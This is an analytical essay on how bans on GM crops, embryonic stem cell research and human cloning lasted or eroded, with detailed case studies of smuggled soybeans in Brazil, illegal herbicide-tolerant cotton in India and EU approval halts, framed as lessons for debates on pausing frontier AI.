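# How bans on GM crops, embryonic stem cell research and human cloning eroded or lasted, and what that implies for frontier AI

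## Kinds of technology ban and how to tell whether one holds

A technology ban is a government rule meant to stop people from making, using, selling or studying something. Since the 1990s governments have placed various bans on genetically modified (GM) crops, human embryonic stem cell research and human cloning. GM crops are plants whose DNA engineers have altered to add a trait, and human embryonic stem cells are cells that laboratories grow from embryos a few days old. Some of these bans collapsed within a few years, others stayed in law while farmers or scientists got around them, and a few still hold. They now come up regularly in arguments over frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models. People who want a halt cite human cloning as a technology that humanity could have pursued but didn't, while people who think a halt is hopeless can point to the smuggling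 of GM seed as evidence that bans fail.

Both arguments depend on knowing what the ban did, and often we don't. This is partly because "ban" covers several legal instruments that bind different people, and partly because when nobody uses a banned technology, it is hard to tell whether the ban is the reason.

### Five legal forms

A criminal prohibition makes the act itself an offence. Section 5 of Canada's *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004) forbids anyone to knowingly "create a human clone by using any technique", or to offer, advertise or pay for the service. The Act defines a human clone as an embryo whose double set of chromosomes comes from a single person, foetus or embryo, so creating the embryo is a crime even if no pregnancy follows. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $500,000, or both, according to Health Canada's *Prohibitions related to scientific research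 and clinical applications*. Britain and Australia, by contrast, forbid cloning for birth but permit it for research.

A moratorium suspends an activity, in principle until someone reviews it. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a moratorium on commercial GM planting that was to run until the end of 2010. Parliament has extended it several times, most recently in June 2025, and it now runs until the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* by the federal biosafety committee (SECB). It exempts field trials, food and animal feed, and the Swiss authorities have authorised one GM soya and three GM maize strains for food and feed.

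A technology can also be banned in practice when a law requires approval and officials don't grant it. This kind of ban doesn't need a vote, because officials can simply leave applications undecided. The Standard's *Government lifts ban on GMO, Okays cultivation and importation* describes Kenya as having been "reluctant to approve" the import or planting of GM food crops from November 2012. The Swiss moratorium also works by withholding approval, but it does so explicitly, by barring the authorities from issuing authorisations, as SWI swissinfo.ch reported.

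Kenya is also an example of an import ban, and its case shows how hard it can be to tell whether one is in force. The government lifted its ban in October 2022. Farmers' and environmental groups sued, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal blocked the government from importing GM organisms, according to NationofChange's *Kenya Court of Appeal blocks government's import of GMOs* (2025). In July 2026 the country's biosafety regulator told customs and plant-health officers that every GM import needed its clearance, according to allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026). That looks more like a permit system than a flat ban. Two months later, drought had left Kenya needing to import about two million of the four million tonnes of maize it uses in a year. Wandile Sihlobo, in allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026), was still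 urging the government to lift the ban.

A funding limit withholds public money from an activity that stays legal. Every year the US Congress adds the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to its health budget, denying federal money to research that destroys human embryos. Both chambers kept it in their bills for 2026, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025) by the ERLC, a Southern Baptist policy group that supports the clause. A scientist with a private donor can ignore it. A criminal ban applies to everyone in the country, an import ban to traders at the border, and a funding limit only to people who want the government's money.

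### The three technologies

To make a GM crop, engineers add a gene, usually from an unrelated species, to the DNA of a plant cell and grow a whole plant from that cell. They usually do this to give the crop a desired characteristic, as Oloo explains in *Kenya has lifted its ban on genetically modified crops*. The plant then passes the added gene on as it does its other genes. Soybean flowers mostly pollinate themselves, so a plant with two copies of the gene produces seed with two copies, and a farmer can save part of the harvest to sow next year or sell to a neighbour. Saving seed works less well with hybrid maize, because saved hybrid seed yields poorly and, if the hybrid carries one copy of the gene, about a quarter of the next generation will have none. GM seed also looks like ordinary seed, so inspectors need a test to identify it. Smuggled soybean seed could therefore multiply across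 Brazil with no further help from the company that developed it.

An embryonic stem cell line starts from an embryo about five days after fertilisation, when it is a hollow ball of a hundred or so cells. The embryo is typically left over from fertility treatment. A technician removes the clump of cells inside, which destroys the embryo, and puts them in a dish where they can divide without specialising. Every few days the laboratory splits the crowded culture into fresh dishes. If the cells are still dividing after months, and can still turn into the body's various tissues, they are a line. In theory such cells can become any type of cell in the human body, and Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, attribute the enthusiasm about medical uses to that property. The laboratory can freeze vials of the cells and ship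 them to colleagues, who thaw them and grow their own stock, so one embryo can supply laboratories on several continents for decades. Lawmakers can therefore treat deriving a new line and working on an old one as separate acts, as the US funding rule of 2001 did by setting a cut-off date.

Nuclear transfer is the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. A technician removes the nucleus from an egg, injects a body cell, and stimulates the egg to divide. The resulting embryo has the same nuclear DNA as the person or animal that gave the body cell. (The egg still contributes its mitochondrial DNA, which Health Canada puts at less than 1% of the total.) These steps are the same whatever the embryo is for. Transferring it to a uterus to bring about a birth is reproductive cloning. Taking it apart for stem cells that match the donor is research cloning, which many official documents call therapeutic.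 So a country that permits research cloning will have people who can perform every step of reproductive cloning except the transfer to a uterus. But a cloned embryo can't easily be used to make more copies, as a soybean or a cell line can, because each new attempt needs fresh human eggs and skilled technicians.

### Lasting, obeying and getting around

*Durability* is how long a restriction stays in law with its scope intact. *Compliance* is how far the people it binds do what it requires. A restriction can have either without the other. A speed limit can stand unchanged for decades while most drivers exceed it. The US government complied with its 2001 stem cell rule throughout but still repealed it in March 2009. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) records that no federal money was available until then for lines derived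 after the cut-off.

The words "with its scope intact" matter because legislators can narrow a rule without repealing it. The Swiss government wants a separate law for newer plant-breeding techniques such as gene editing. If parliament passes one, the moratorium could still be in force after twenty-five years but cover much less than voters intended in 2005.

*Circumvention* means doing the restricted thing despite the rule, either by breaking it (planting smuggled seed) or by using a gap in it (paying for the research with a private gift). *Jurisdiction shopping* means moving the activity, or the people and money behind it, to a place with looser rules. This is often legal, so the restricted work can go ahead abroad even when everyone at home complies.

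A *substitute* is a permitted technique that delivers much of what the restricted one offered, which removes the motive for breaking the rule. Induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, for example, are adult cells that scientists have reprogrammed to behave much like embryonic ones. Health Canada thinks they will probably replace research cloning. If they do, Canadian laboratories will obey the ban on research cloning mainly because they no longer need the technique.

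Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the desired change in behaviour that the rule causes. His standard example of compliance without effectiveness is whaling. For most of their history the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect and the treaties had almost no effect. Even the compliance was partly fictional, since the Soviet Union appears to have falsified its catch data. A banned activity that seems to have stopped is sometimes only going unreported. Los Angeles, by contrast, failed federal air-quality standards for decades, yet the number of days on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999, which Raustiala attributes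 partly to the Clean Air Act.

Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, calls a law effective if it is a "but-for" cause of what people do, meaning that they would have acted differently without it. High or low compliance can go with high or low effectiveness, so a compliance rate alone doesn't show how effective a law is. Russia met its Kyoto emissions target before it had done anything to cut emissions, because the treaty measured cuts from 1990 levels and the Soviet economy had since collapsed. Meyer's main worry, though, is that people will see violations and wrongly conclude that the law did nothing. States sometimes break a rule to bargain over what it should mean, and some join treaties that they expect to violate at first because they want the pressure to improve.

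### What would have happened without the ban

When a country bans something and nobody does it, the ban may be the cause, or people may have been unwilling or unable to do it anyway. This counterfactual problem affects every case in which the evidence that a ban works is that the banned activity hasn't happened.

People overlook some cases of technological restraint and mistake other delays for restraint. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that historians and strategists undercount restraint because the weapons states built are better known than those they dropped. When a state did turn down a promising technology over its risks, observers tend to decide afterwards that it could never have worked. But Maas's list also includes long delays that no ban caused. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, though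 no rule had prohibited it. For centuries, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because people mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Whether anyone wanted to pursue a technology also depends on who stood to gain from it. The research group AI Impacts' *Resisted technological temptations project* collects cases of apparently valuable technologies that people did not pursue, and records how much value they gave up and why. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three of these cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The benefits to society look enormous, in the case of geoengineering $1–10 trillion a year for an outlay of $1–10 billion. But it is unclear who could have profited, and the group considers this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation.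 If a technology would benefit everyone a little but no investor very much, a ban on it lasting is weak evidence that the ban could withstand strong commercial pressure.

Comparing the restricted field with a neighbouring one that needs similar people and equipment, but that the rule doesn't cover, can help separate the explanations. So can comparing countries with stricter and looser rules. Vakili and colleagues did both. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and compared them with two unrestricted fields, other stem cell research and RNA interference (a way of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time). They then sorted countries into 10 with constrained policies and 34 with flexible ones, and treated the United States separately.

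| Share of world papers, to 2010 | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The constrained countries, including Germany and Japan, had the scientists, since they produced a quarter or more of the papers in the other two fields. The technique also worked, since others were using it. Technical difficulty therefore doesn't explain these countries' smaller share of embryonic stem cell papers, and general scientific weakness is an unlikely explanation. Low demand for the research could still explain it. The researchers counted a country as constrained if either explicit policy or prevailing culture held the work back, and a public that dislikes embryo research could produce both a strict law and a shortage of willing scientists. Shares can also mislead, because a surge in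 some countries lowers everyone else's percentage even if nobody else does less work. Israel and Singapore, for example, each had 4% of the embryonic stem cell papers, against 1% in the other fields.

The choice of comparison can also change the answer. Vakili and colleagues found that the 2001 American rule had no significant effect on the country's total output. According to ITIF (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) found in *Growing Stem Cells* that output was 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected. A 2008 Georgia Tech study, described in Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*, also found the United States "under-performing" relative to its record in other areas of molecular biology. Timing probably explains some of the disagreement, since Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, which American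 scientists later made up.

The third kind of evidence is what people do once the technique becomes feasible. Compliance is evidence that a ban holds only when somebody is able to do the forbidden thing and has a reason to. Canada's Act forbids keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, but according to Health Canada, such an embryo generally could not survive more than a week, so for years Canadians complied because they were unable to break the rule. Similarly, the absence of cloned humans is little evidence that cloning laws worked during any period when nobody could have produced one.

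Repealing a law can also show what effect it had. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, most residents drove much as before, but in the first few months the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%, most of them from out of state. Raustiala takes this to mean that informal norms govern most driving and that the legal limit had a large effect on a few people. Such a small group hardly affects average speeds, but it may be the only group that matters for a ban meant to prevent something from ever happening.

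A ban can delay the point at which a technology becomes feasible, which makes it hard to wait for feasibility before judging whether the ban holds. AI Impacts argues that regulation and public opposition slowed the building of nuclear plants from about 1970, that engineers therefore learned less about building them cheaply, and that the high cost then became a reason not to build. Opponents of geoengineering experiments cite the lack of evidence that the method is safe, but the evidence is lacking in large part because of their opposition. In cases like these, "it was too difficult" and "it was forbidden" can both explain why a technology was not used. Cloning partly avoids this problem because laws against human cloning generally do not restrict animal cloning, and progress in other primates gives at least a rough date for when someone could have tried it in people.

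## Banned seed in the fields: Brazilian soybeans and Indian cotton

Soybean growers in Brazil and cotton growers in India could break their countries' rules on GM crops and had reason to, and a great many did. That makes these bans easier to judge than a ban on something nobody can yet do. Brazil legalised its illegal soybeans within seven years. India legalised an insect-resistant cotton within months of discovering it in farmers' fields, but a newer cotton that tolerates weedkiller has spread for nearly a decade without approval and with little enforcement.

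### Brazil bans a soybean its farmers already have

The soybean was Monsanto's Roundup Ready, which survives glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup. A grower can spray the whole field after the crop has come up and kill only the weeds. Argentine farmers adopted it quickly. According to *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, a black market in saved seed kept prices low, because Monsanto had failed to get a patent there and farmers ignored a 1973 law requiring certified seed. By 2001 about 90% of Argentina's soybean crop was Roundup Ready.

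Monsanto applied for approval of its GM soybeans in Brazil in June 1998. Borges's *GMO Timeline in Brazil* records two rounds of litigation that followed. On 16 September 1998 a federal judge ruled for the consumer group IDEC and barred the government from registering the soybeans without an environmental assessment. The national biosafety commission, CTNBio, still endorsed the crop eight days later, and the court's restriction ended in November. In June 1999 IDEC won a broader order that prohibited planting and sale until the government had written safety and labelling rules. The judge also asked Monsanto for an environmental study. Monsanto appealed and lost, and the case then remained before a three-judge panel for years.

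The ban came from the courts, and the federal president didn't want it. Bauer (2006), in *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil*, reports that the science and agriculture ministries backed GM crops while the environment and health ministries supported the moratorium. The seed was also already in Brazil when Monsanto applied. Four months earlier, in February 1998, police in Rio Grande do Sul, the southernmost state, had confiscated sacks of seed smuggled from Argentina. The state shares a border of about 500 kilometres with Argentina and has a long tradition of smuggling across it.

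Rio Grande do Sul was also where officials tried hardest to enforce the ban. The Workers' Party won the state in October 1998 and declared it a GM-free zone. In late 1999 its inspectors ran 700 tests on grain silos, seized 3,588 sacks of GM soybeans (about 215 tonnes) and referred 24 producers to the federal police. The big farmers' federation, FARSUL, responded with roadblocks and refused to cooperate. On 11 November the vice-governor offered a compromise in which the state would suspend enforcement for three weeks so that farmers could swap their GM seed for conventional seed at the state bank's expense, but FARSUL walked out. On 8 December the state parliament ended enforcement on the grounds that GM crops were a federal matter. A court restored the state's powers in November 2000, but the party lost the next election.

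The public wanted the ban, but most people did not support prosecuting farmers who broke it. In a 1999 poll that Bauer cites, 72% of respondents said they would not buy GM food, but only 35% thought that farmers who planted GM crops should be prosecuted.

Nobody knew how much of the crop was GM, because official statistics did not cover illegal crops. Most people who offered estimates had a stake in the answer.

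| Date | GM share of soybeans | Who estimated it | Their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1998 | 15% of Rio Grande do Sul | The state's outgoing agriculture secretary | Political rival of the incoming GM-free government |
| September 1999 | 30% of Rio Grande do Sul | The main seed producer | Stood to lose sales to smuggled seed |
| November 1999 | 4% of Rio Grande do Sul | The new agriculture secretary, using his own test kits | Was defending the GM-free policy |
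| March 2003 | 12% of Brazil | Agriculture Ministry | Minister wanted legalisation |
| 2003 | 10–20% of Brazil | US Department of Agriculture | Washington was promoting GM crops abroad |
| 2003 | 80% of Rio Grande do Sul | *Food Chemical News*, a trade newsletter | No obvious stake |

The estimates of 30% and 4% are two months apart and can't both be right. The secretary asked the federal police to investigate the higher one. By 2003 the national figures roughly agreed. The ministry's 12% is 6 million tonnes out of 49 million, and most of the 6 million came from Rio Grande do Sul (Agência Brasil, *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified*, 2003).

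### Why Brazil legalised the crop instead of burning it

Pressure from China, the world's largest soybean importer, finally moved the Brazilian government to act. In June 2001 China announced that it would accept GM soybeans only if the exporting country had approved them. In January 2003 it turned down Brazil's first application, partly because Brazil did not officially acknowledge growing GM soybeans.

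Enforcing the law at home looked worse. The agriculture minister wanted prompt legalisation and the environment minister opposed it, but Schnepf reports that both accepted that strict enforcement would mean burning every GM field and imprisoning the growers for one to three years. On the Agriculture Ministry's estimate, and at 2002 export prices, this would have destroyed about a billion dollars' worth of soybeans. Even testing one harvest to sort the crop would have cost $277 million, according to the national farm federation, which had an incentive to quote a high figure.

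The government therefore gave way one season at a time. A decree of March 2003 let farmers sell the crop they had already grown but made no provision for the next one. In August one member of the appeal panel lifted the ban, but in September the other two restored it. With planting due to start in October, the vice-president signed a second decree on 25 September. It allowed farmers to plant GM seed saved from their own harvest, in the same state, provided they sold none of it as seed and signed a pledge of good conduct. In December this became an ordinary law, without the clause that had made growers solely liable for environmental damage. Each measure was temporary, but each permitted planting produced another harvest that the government had to let farmers sell.

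Paraná, two states north of Rio Grande do Sul, tried to keep GM soybeans out. In October 2003 its legislators banned their planting, processing and sale and closed the state's ports to them, including Paranaguá, which was due to handle more than a quarter of Brazil's soybean exports, by Borges's figures. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court later struck the law down.

Congress settled the matter with the Biosafety Law of 2005, which passed by 352 votes to 60. The bill also covered embryonic stem cell research, and the campaign for it focused mostly on medicine, bringing patients in wheelchairs into parliament in front of television cameras, so it isn't clear how many of the 352 votes were for GM soybeans. The law made CTNBio's safety findings conclusive, so no other agency could block a crop on safety grounds once the commission had cleared it (Franke, Greco and colleagues, 2009, *The institutional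 and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil*). By then GM varieties covered an estimated 60–65% of the soybean area. The consulting firm Céleres put the share at 88.8% in 2012, according to Global Issues' *A Decade of Legal GM Soy in Brazil*.

### How Monsanto came to collect royalties

Monsanto, like the government, had no control over the smuggled seed. American farmers paid a technology fee of about $7.44 per 50-pound bag of seed and agreed not to save any. Brazilian farmers paid no fee, and in 2003 Monsanto still had no patent in Brazil that would let it sue them.

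In 2004 Monsanto reached an agreement with Brazil's seed producers and soybean mills that let farmers pay the royalty when they bought seed or when they delivered the harvest. If a farmer declared a load to be conventional, the mill could test it. If more than 5% was Roundup Ready, the farmer owed one and a half times the royalty, plus the cost of the test.

If the ordinary royalty on a load is *r* and the test costs *t*, an honest farmer pays *r*. A dishonest one pays nothing if the mill doesn't test and 1.5*r* + *t* if it does. Hiding GM soybeans saves money on average only if the chance of a test is below *r*/(1.5*r* + *t*), which is always less than two-thirds. A government would struggle to inspect at such a high rate across millions of hectares, but mills can do it because every load has to pass through one and the strip tests are quick and cheap.

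State inspectors had used the same bottleneck in 1999, when they tested silos. Farmers caught in those tests stood to lose their harvest, and they would block roads to save it. They had much less reason to fight over a fee, especially one that made their crop legitimate.

### Insect-resistant cotton in Gujarat

Indian farmers also grew a GM crop before it was approved. Bt cotton carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton. In 2001, while Monsanto's Indian partner, Mahyco, was still waiting for permission to sell Bt cotton, it turned up in thousands of hectares in the western state of Gujarat. The seed came from a local company, Navbharat, which Monsanto and Mahyco accused of stealing their gene. Farmers then began crossing the plants with other varieties themselves.

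*Agricultural biotechnology in India* (2005) is scathing about the official response. It says that farmers were happy, politicians did not care, and regulators thought it enough to send a few committees. In 2002 the government approved Mahyco's Bt cotton hybrids but not Navbharat's, so the seed that had spread the trait remained illegal even though the trait itself was now legal.

It's hard to be sure that the illegal planting caused the approval, since Mahyco had been running trials for years and might have got its permit in 2002 regardless. But the illegal crop did make refusal pointless, because farmers already had the trait. Refusal was easier where no illegal crop existed. The regulator cleared an insect-resistant eggplant in 2009, but the environment minister then imposed an indefinite moratorium on it (Kolady and Herring, 2014, *Regulation of Genetically Engineered Crops in India*).

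### Herbicide-tolerant cotton

Monsanto's next cotton combined insect resistance with tolerance of glyphosate. Mahyco-Monsanto, the two companies' joint venture, applied for approval in 2015 and withdrew the next year, objecting to government policy on sharing its technology. According to Subash's *Silent spread* (2025), Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, resubmitted the application in 2021. In October 2022 a sub-committee of the regulator recommended the cotton. The regulator itself had not approved it, although the news appeared under headlines such as the Genetic Literacy Project's *India approves first genetically-modified crops in 20 years* (2022). In June 2023 the regulator asked Mahyco for a new dossier on the cotton's pest resistance and a new socio-economic analysis, Business Standard reported in *Bt cotton approval delayed as regulator seeks fresh inputs from developer*. The seed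 industry says Mahyco applied again in 2024.

Indian farmers planted the cotton without waiting for approval. Ram Kaundinya, then head of the Federation of Seed Industry of India, told Telangana Today, in *Illegal HtBt cotton acreage continues to rise*, that it would cover about a fifth of the country's cotton area. The newest estimate is higher, and comes from a study that the South Asia Biotechnology Centre published on 7 October 2026. The centre surveyed farmers, traced supply chains and tested plants in 16 districts across four states. It estimated that the illegal crop covered 6.5 to 7.2 million acres in 2025–26, or 24–30% of India's cotton, according to Business Standard's *Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026).

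That percentage looks slightly high. *India Cotton Output Falls to 290.91 Lakh Bales in FY26* (2026) gives the government's figure for the year's cotton area as 11.48 million hectares, and on that base the same acreage comes to 23–25%. The study's count of seed packets, 12.5 million illegal ones in a market of 55 million, also supports the lower end. Its rates for individual states, which Jha (2026) reports in *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* as 58% in Maharashtra and 66% in Telangana, are harder to accept. Those two states plant more than five million hectares of cotton, so if the rates held across both, their illegal acreage alone would exceed the study's total for the whole country. The rates probably describe only the districts sampled. India has approved the traits in ordinary Bt cotton, so most of the 98.2% of samples that carried a GM trait could be lawful, though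 Jha takes that figure to mean that nearly all the cotton was illegal.

Two seed-industry associations, including Kaundinya's federation, supported the study and released it while demanding that the government approve the cotton. A high estimate helps their case, and their members lose business to the black market. Sales of Bollgard II, the main legal seed, fell by 22.3% between 2022 and 2026. The Centre for Civil Society, a free-market think tank that wants lighter regulation, had earlier estimated that illegal sales rose from 3.5 million packets in 2017 to 7.5 million in 2020–21.

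The best check on the industry's claims comes from a critic of the trade. Subash, a doctoral student in economics, surveyed more than 80 farming households in five villages of Madhya Pradesh in 2025. All of them knew that the seed was probably illegal, and nearly half admitted having bought it at least once in the past five years. Five villages are too few to estimate the national acreage, but the results suggest that the industry hasn't invented the problem. The government should know more than any of these sources. It set up a committee to investigate in 2018 but never published the report, according to *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide tolerant cotton*.

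Enforcement consists mostly of occasional raids on sellers. In June 2025 the authorities in Maharashtra seized just over 700 packets of seed, fewer than one in ten thousand of those the industry thinks farmers bought that season. A year later police in Telangana broke up a ring that was packing fake cotton seed in counterfeit pouches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Cotton Seed Racket Busted; Rs 30 Lakh Worth Duplicate Items Seized* (2026). Growers have little to fear, and some have planted the cotton in open protest, under the slogan quoted in the title of the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Let the government arrest us’* (2021). Kaundinya points out that nobody tests the plants, although an inspector could do so as soon as the first leaf appears.

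### One farmer's choice

According to the industry-backed study, weeding cotton by hand costs ₹12,000–15,000 an acre, while spraying glyphosate costs ₹750–850. Subash found illegal seed packets selling for ₹1,500–2,100 and legal ones for ₹900–1,000, and Kaundinya says that farmers use three packets on two acres. At the least favourable end of every range, a farmer who buys illegal seed saves ₹11,150 an acre on weeding and pays ₹1,800 more for seed, a gain of ₹9,350 an acre, or about ₹23,000 a hectare.

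The penalty side needs assumed figures, which are only illustrative. Suppose that a farmer who is caught loses a crop worth ₹100,000 and pays a fine of ₹100,000. If *G* is the gain, *L* the loss on being caught and *p* the chance of being caught, planting pays as long as

*G* > *p* × *L*

With *G* at ₹23,000 and *L* at ₹200,000, planting the illegal seed is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 11.5%. If the real chance is one in a thousand (also an assumption, and perhaps too high), the expected penalty is ₹200. To deter this farmer by the size of the penalty alone, the state would have to threaten a loss of ₹23 million for a single hectare, more than any court would impose or any smallholder could pay.

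The result doesn't depend much on the industry's figure for weeding costs. A family that does some of its own weeding, and would spend only ₹6,000 an acre without the banned seed, still gains about ₹8,300 a hectare by planting it. Inspectors would have to catch one in 24 such farmers to deter the rest.

Bad seed is a bigger worry for the family than the police. If a packet has a one-in-five chance of failing and halving the harvest (again, illustrative figures), the expected loss is ₹10,000, which is fifty times the expected penalty and more than the family's whole gain.

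### What the buyers risk

Illegal seed sometimes fails. The Hans India's *Protect Yields and Soil Health* reports that yields in some areas have dropped from 10–15 quintals to 4–6 (a quintal is 100 kilograms), though weather and pests were also partly responsible. The article is built largely on interviews with companies that sell legal seed. Subash, who had no such commercial interest, found something similar in one village. Farmers there who had tried a brand called Killer harvested less per hectare than ordinary Bt cotton yields, and many went back to legal seed.

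They had nobody to complain to. Thirty farmers in that village had received their seed packets off a bus, through middlemen, sometimes at isolated meeting points and always without a receipt. Another farmer said the distributor named on his packet might not exist. Illegal seed falls outside India's seed laws, so buyers have no guarantee of quality and no claim if the crop dies.

Some of the genes are also untested, at least by India's regulator. Nearly 42% of the samples in the 2026 study carried four added genes, including Vip3A, an insect-resistance gene that India has never approved. Glyphosate use rose by more than a quarter in a year, much of it sold unlabelled in 20-litre drums, and repeated spraying of one weedkiller breeds weeds that survive it. Pollen can also carry the trait into ordinary cotton on neighbouring smallholdings, so other farmers bear some of the risk.

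Brazil's growers faced other problems. Rio Grande do Sul lost its European customers to other Brazilian states, and the smuggled varieties, bred for Argentina, displaced seed that local breeders had adapted to the climate. During the 2004 drought, farmers in the state reported yields 6% lower from GM plants than from conventional ones.

### The stealth seeds argument

Ronald Herring, a political scientist at Cornell University, called crops like these "stealth seeds" in 2007. He argued that central control of a GM crop fails once farmers want the crop and can reproduce it. Inspectors can't see the trait, and cutting off the original supplier comes too late. Buyer and seller both gain, so neither reports the other. The offenders are also numerous, scattered and able to vote. On this view, the company that owns the gene is as helpless as the biosafety regulator, and both campaigners against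 GM crops and the firms that sell them overestimate how much anyone controls the seed. People now make a similar argument about AI models whose weights anyone can copy.

Rio Grande do Sul fits the argument well, as does Paraguay, where pirated seed had reached an estimated 69% of the soybean area by 2003, but the rest of Brazil does not. Farmers in Paraná and Mato Grosso were under the same court order and in the same country as the smuggled seed, yet they kept planting mostly conventional soybeans. Bauer credits the higher prices that European and Japanese buyers paid for them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Schnepf saw no premium big enough to offset the savings from GM seed, and farmers told Franke and colleagues that they rarely received one. In Mato Grosso, biology was probably another reason. Soybeans flower according to day length, so Argentine varieties do badly that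 much closer to the equator, and farmers there needed breeders to move the gene into local varieties. Paraná's government destroyed smuggled seed and campaigned to keep farmers on its side. Farmers could break the ban because they could copy the seed, but they also needed a variety that suited their land and a reason to prefer it.

Monsanto's royalties are also a problem for Herring's argument. Farmers could still copy the seed after 2004, but the company got paid because it stopped trying to control the seed and charged for the harvest instead.

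Indian cotton fits Herring's argument less well than it first appears to. Most of it is hybrid, so farmers buy new seed every year instead of saving it. In Argentina, where anyone could save soybeans, the black market made seed cheap, but Indian farmers pay up to twice the legal price for illegal cotton seed, which they probably wouldn't do if they could grow their own. The copying is done by seed producers, who cross the gene into their own lines. Kaundinya says most of them are in Gujarat, so the government would have far fewer places to police than if the copying took place on millions of farms. The industry isn't very secretive either, since it has brand names, WhatsApp groups and sales agents who take farmers on free trips. India's failure to stop it therefore owes more to a lack of will than Herring allows.

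### Why India hasn't legalised the second cotton

Brazil could not leave its soybeans illegal, because China wanted an official approval before it would buy them. No comparable buyer is pressing India over cotton. Indian farmers already have the seed and don't expect punishment, so the government can leave the application undecided without losing a harvest or an export market.

Timing mattered as well. In 2002 the regulator had a finished application from Mahyco to approve. When the herbicide-tolerant cotton began to spread, the developer had just withdrawn, so for five years there was nothing to approve. Herbicide tolerance is also harder to defend. Bt cotton let farmers spray less insecticide, while the new trait is useful only if they spray glyphosate, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes as probably carcinogenic to humans.

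Opposition also comes from close to the government. In June 2026 the Bharatiya Kisan Sangh, a farmers' union from the same Hindu nationalist movement as the ruling party, called for the withdrawal of even the approved Bt cotton (Organiser, *Bharatiya Kisan Sangh demands centre to de-notify BT Cotton*, 2026). The seed industry, which complains of a lost technology, is therefore arguing against people whom ministers can't easily ignore.

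As of early December 2026, Bt cotton is still the only GM crop that Indian farmers may legally grow. A panel of ministers began reviewing GM food crops in February, focusing on field trials of mustard, according to *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026). In 2024 the Supreme Court told the government to write a national policy on GM crops within four months, but a year later the government still had not written one.

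The United States, which wants to sell India more farm produce, is pushing on a different part of the rules, the limits on GM imports. Most American maize and soybeans are GM, which is partly why talks had stalled by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Trade Talks May Be Cracking India’s Opposition to GM Crops* (2025). The two governments announced a framework in February 2026. By late October they had nearly finished a first phase, and a coalition of more than 100 farm groups was protesting that it would end tariffs on maize and soybean oil, as Reuters reported in *India says trade deal with US will not hurt its farmers* (2026). Agriculture was still under negotiation in mid-November, according to Outlook India's *A Tariff Advantage, Not Yet A Trade Deal* (2026). The research agency BMI expects India to keep its restrictions on GM imports, although it also says that the rising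 cost of poultry feed has pushed the government to reconsider. Even if India allowed imports of GM maize, that would not advance the cotton application, because India decides separately on importing grain and planting seed.

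## Planting bans and trade rulings: the European Union and Mexico

The European Union and Mexico also regulate GM grain imports separately from the planting of GM seed. Both import large amounts of GM grain for animal feed but keep GM crops out of nearly all their own fields. Their farmers seem to have mostly obeyed the planting bans, unlike the soybean growers of Rio Grande do Sul and the cotton growers of India. Exporting countries have also challenged both before trade panels and won, so the two cases show how a trade ruling affects a ban.

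### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Companies needed EU-wide approval to sell a GM crop, and the EU granted none after October 1998. This amounted to a ban, although the EU never passed a law against GM crops and so had none to repeal. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The five countries held 30 of the member states' 87 weighted votes, and 26 were enough to deny the others the required majority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still have approved crops after a deadlocked vote, but it stopped putting them forward.

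The EU approved Monsanto's GM maize MON810 in April 1998, just before the halt. The maize carries a Bt gene, as India's Bt cotton does, and kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stems.

The halt ended in May 2004, a month after the labelling and tracing rules took effect. The Commission first approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn, for sale as food but not for planting. The EU has since cleared dozens of GM crops for import but only one more for planting, a starch potato called Amflora from the German chemical company BASF. The Commission approved it in 2010, and BASF gave up on it two years later.

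### The trade ruling of 2006

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, while the halt was still on. The EU denied that it had a moratorium. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that one had begun in June 1999 and had caused "undue delay", which the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health forbids. The panel found similar delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also ruled against nine bans that six national governments had imposed on crops the EU had already approved, because no proper risk assessment supported them. It did not rule on whether GM crops are safe, or on whether a country may require prior approval for them.

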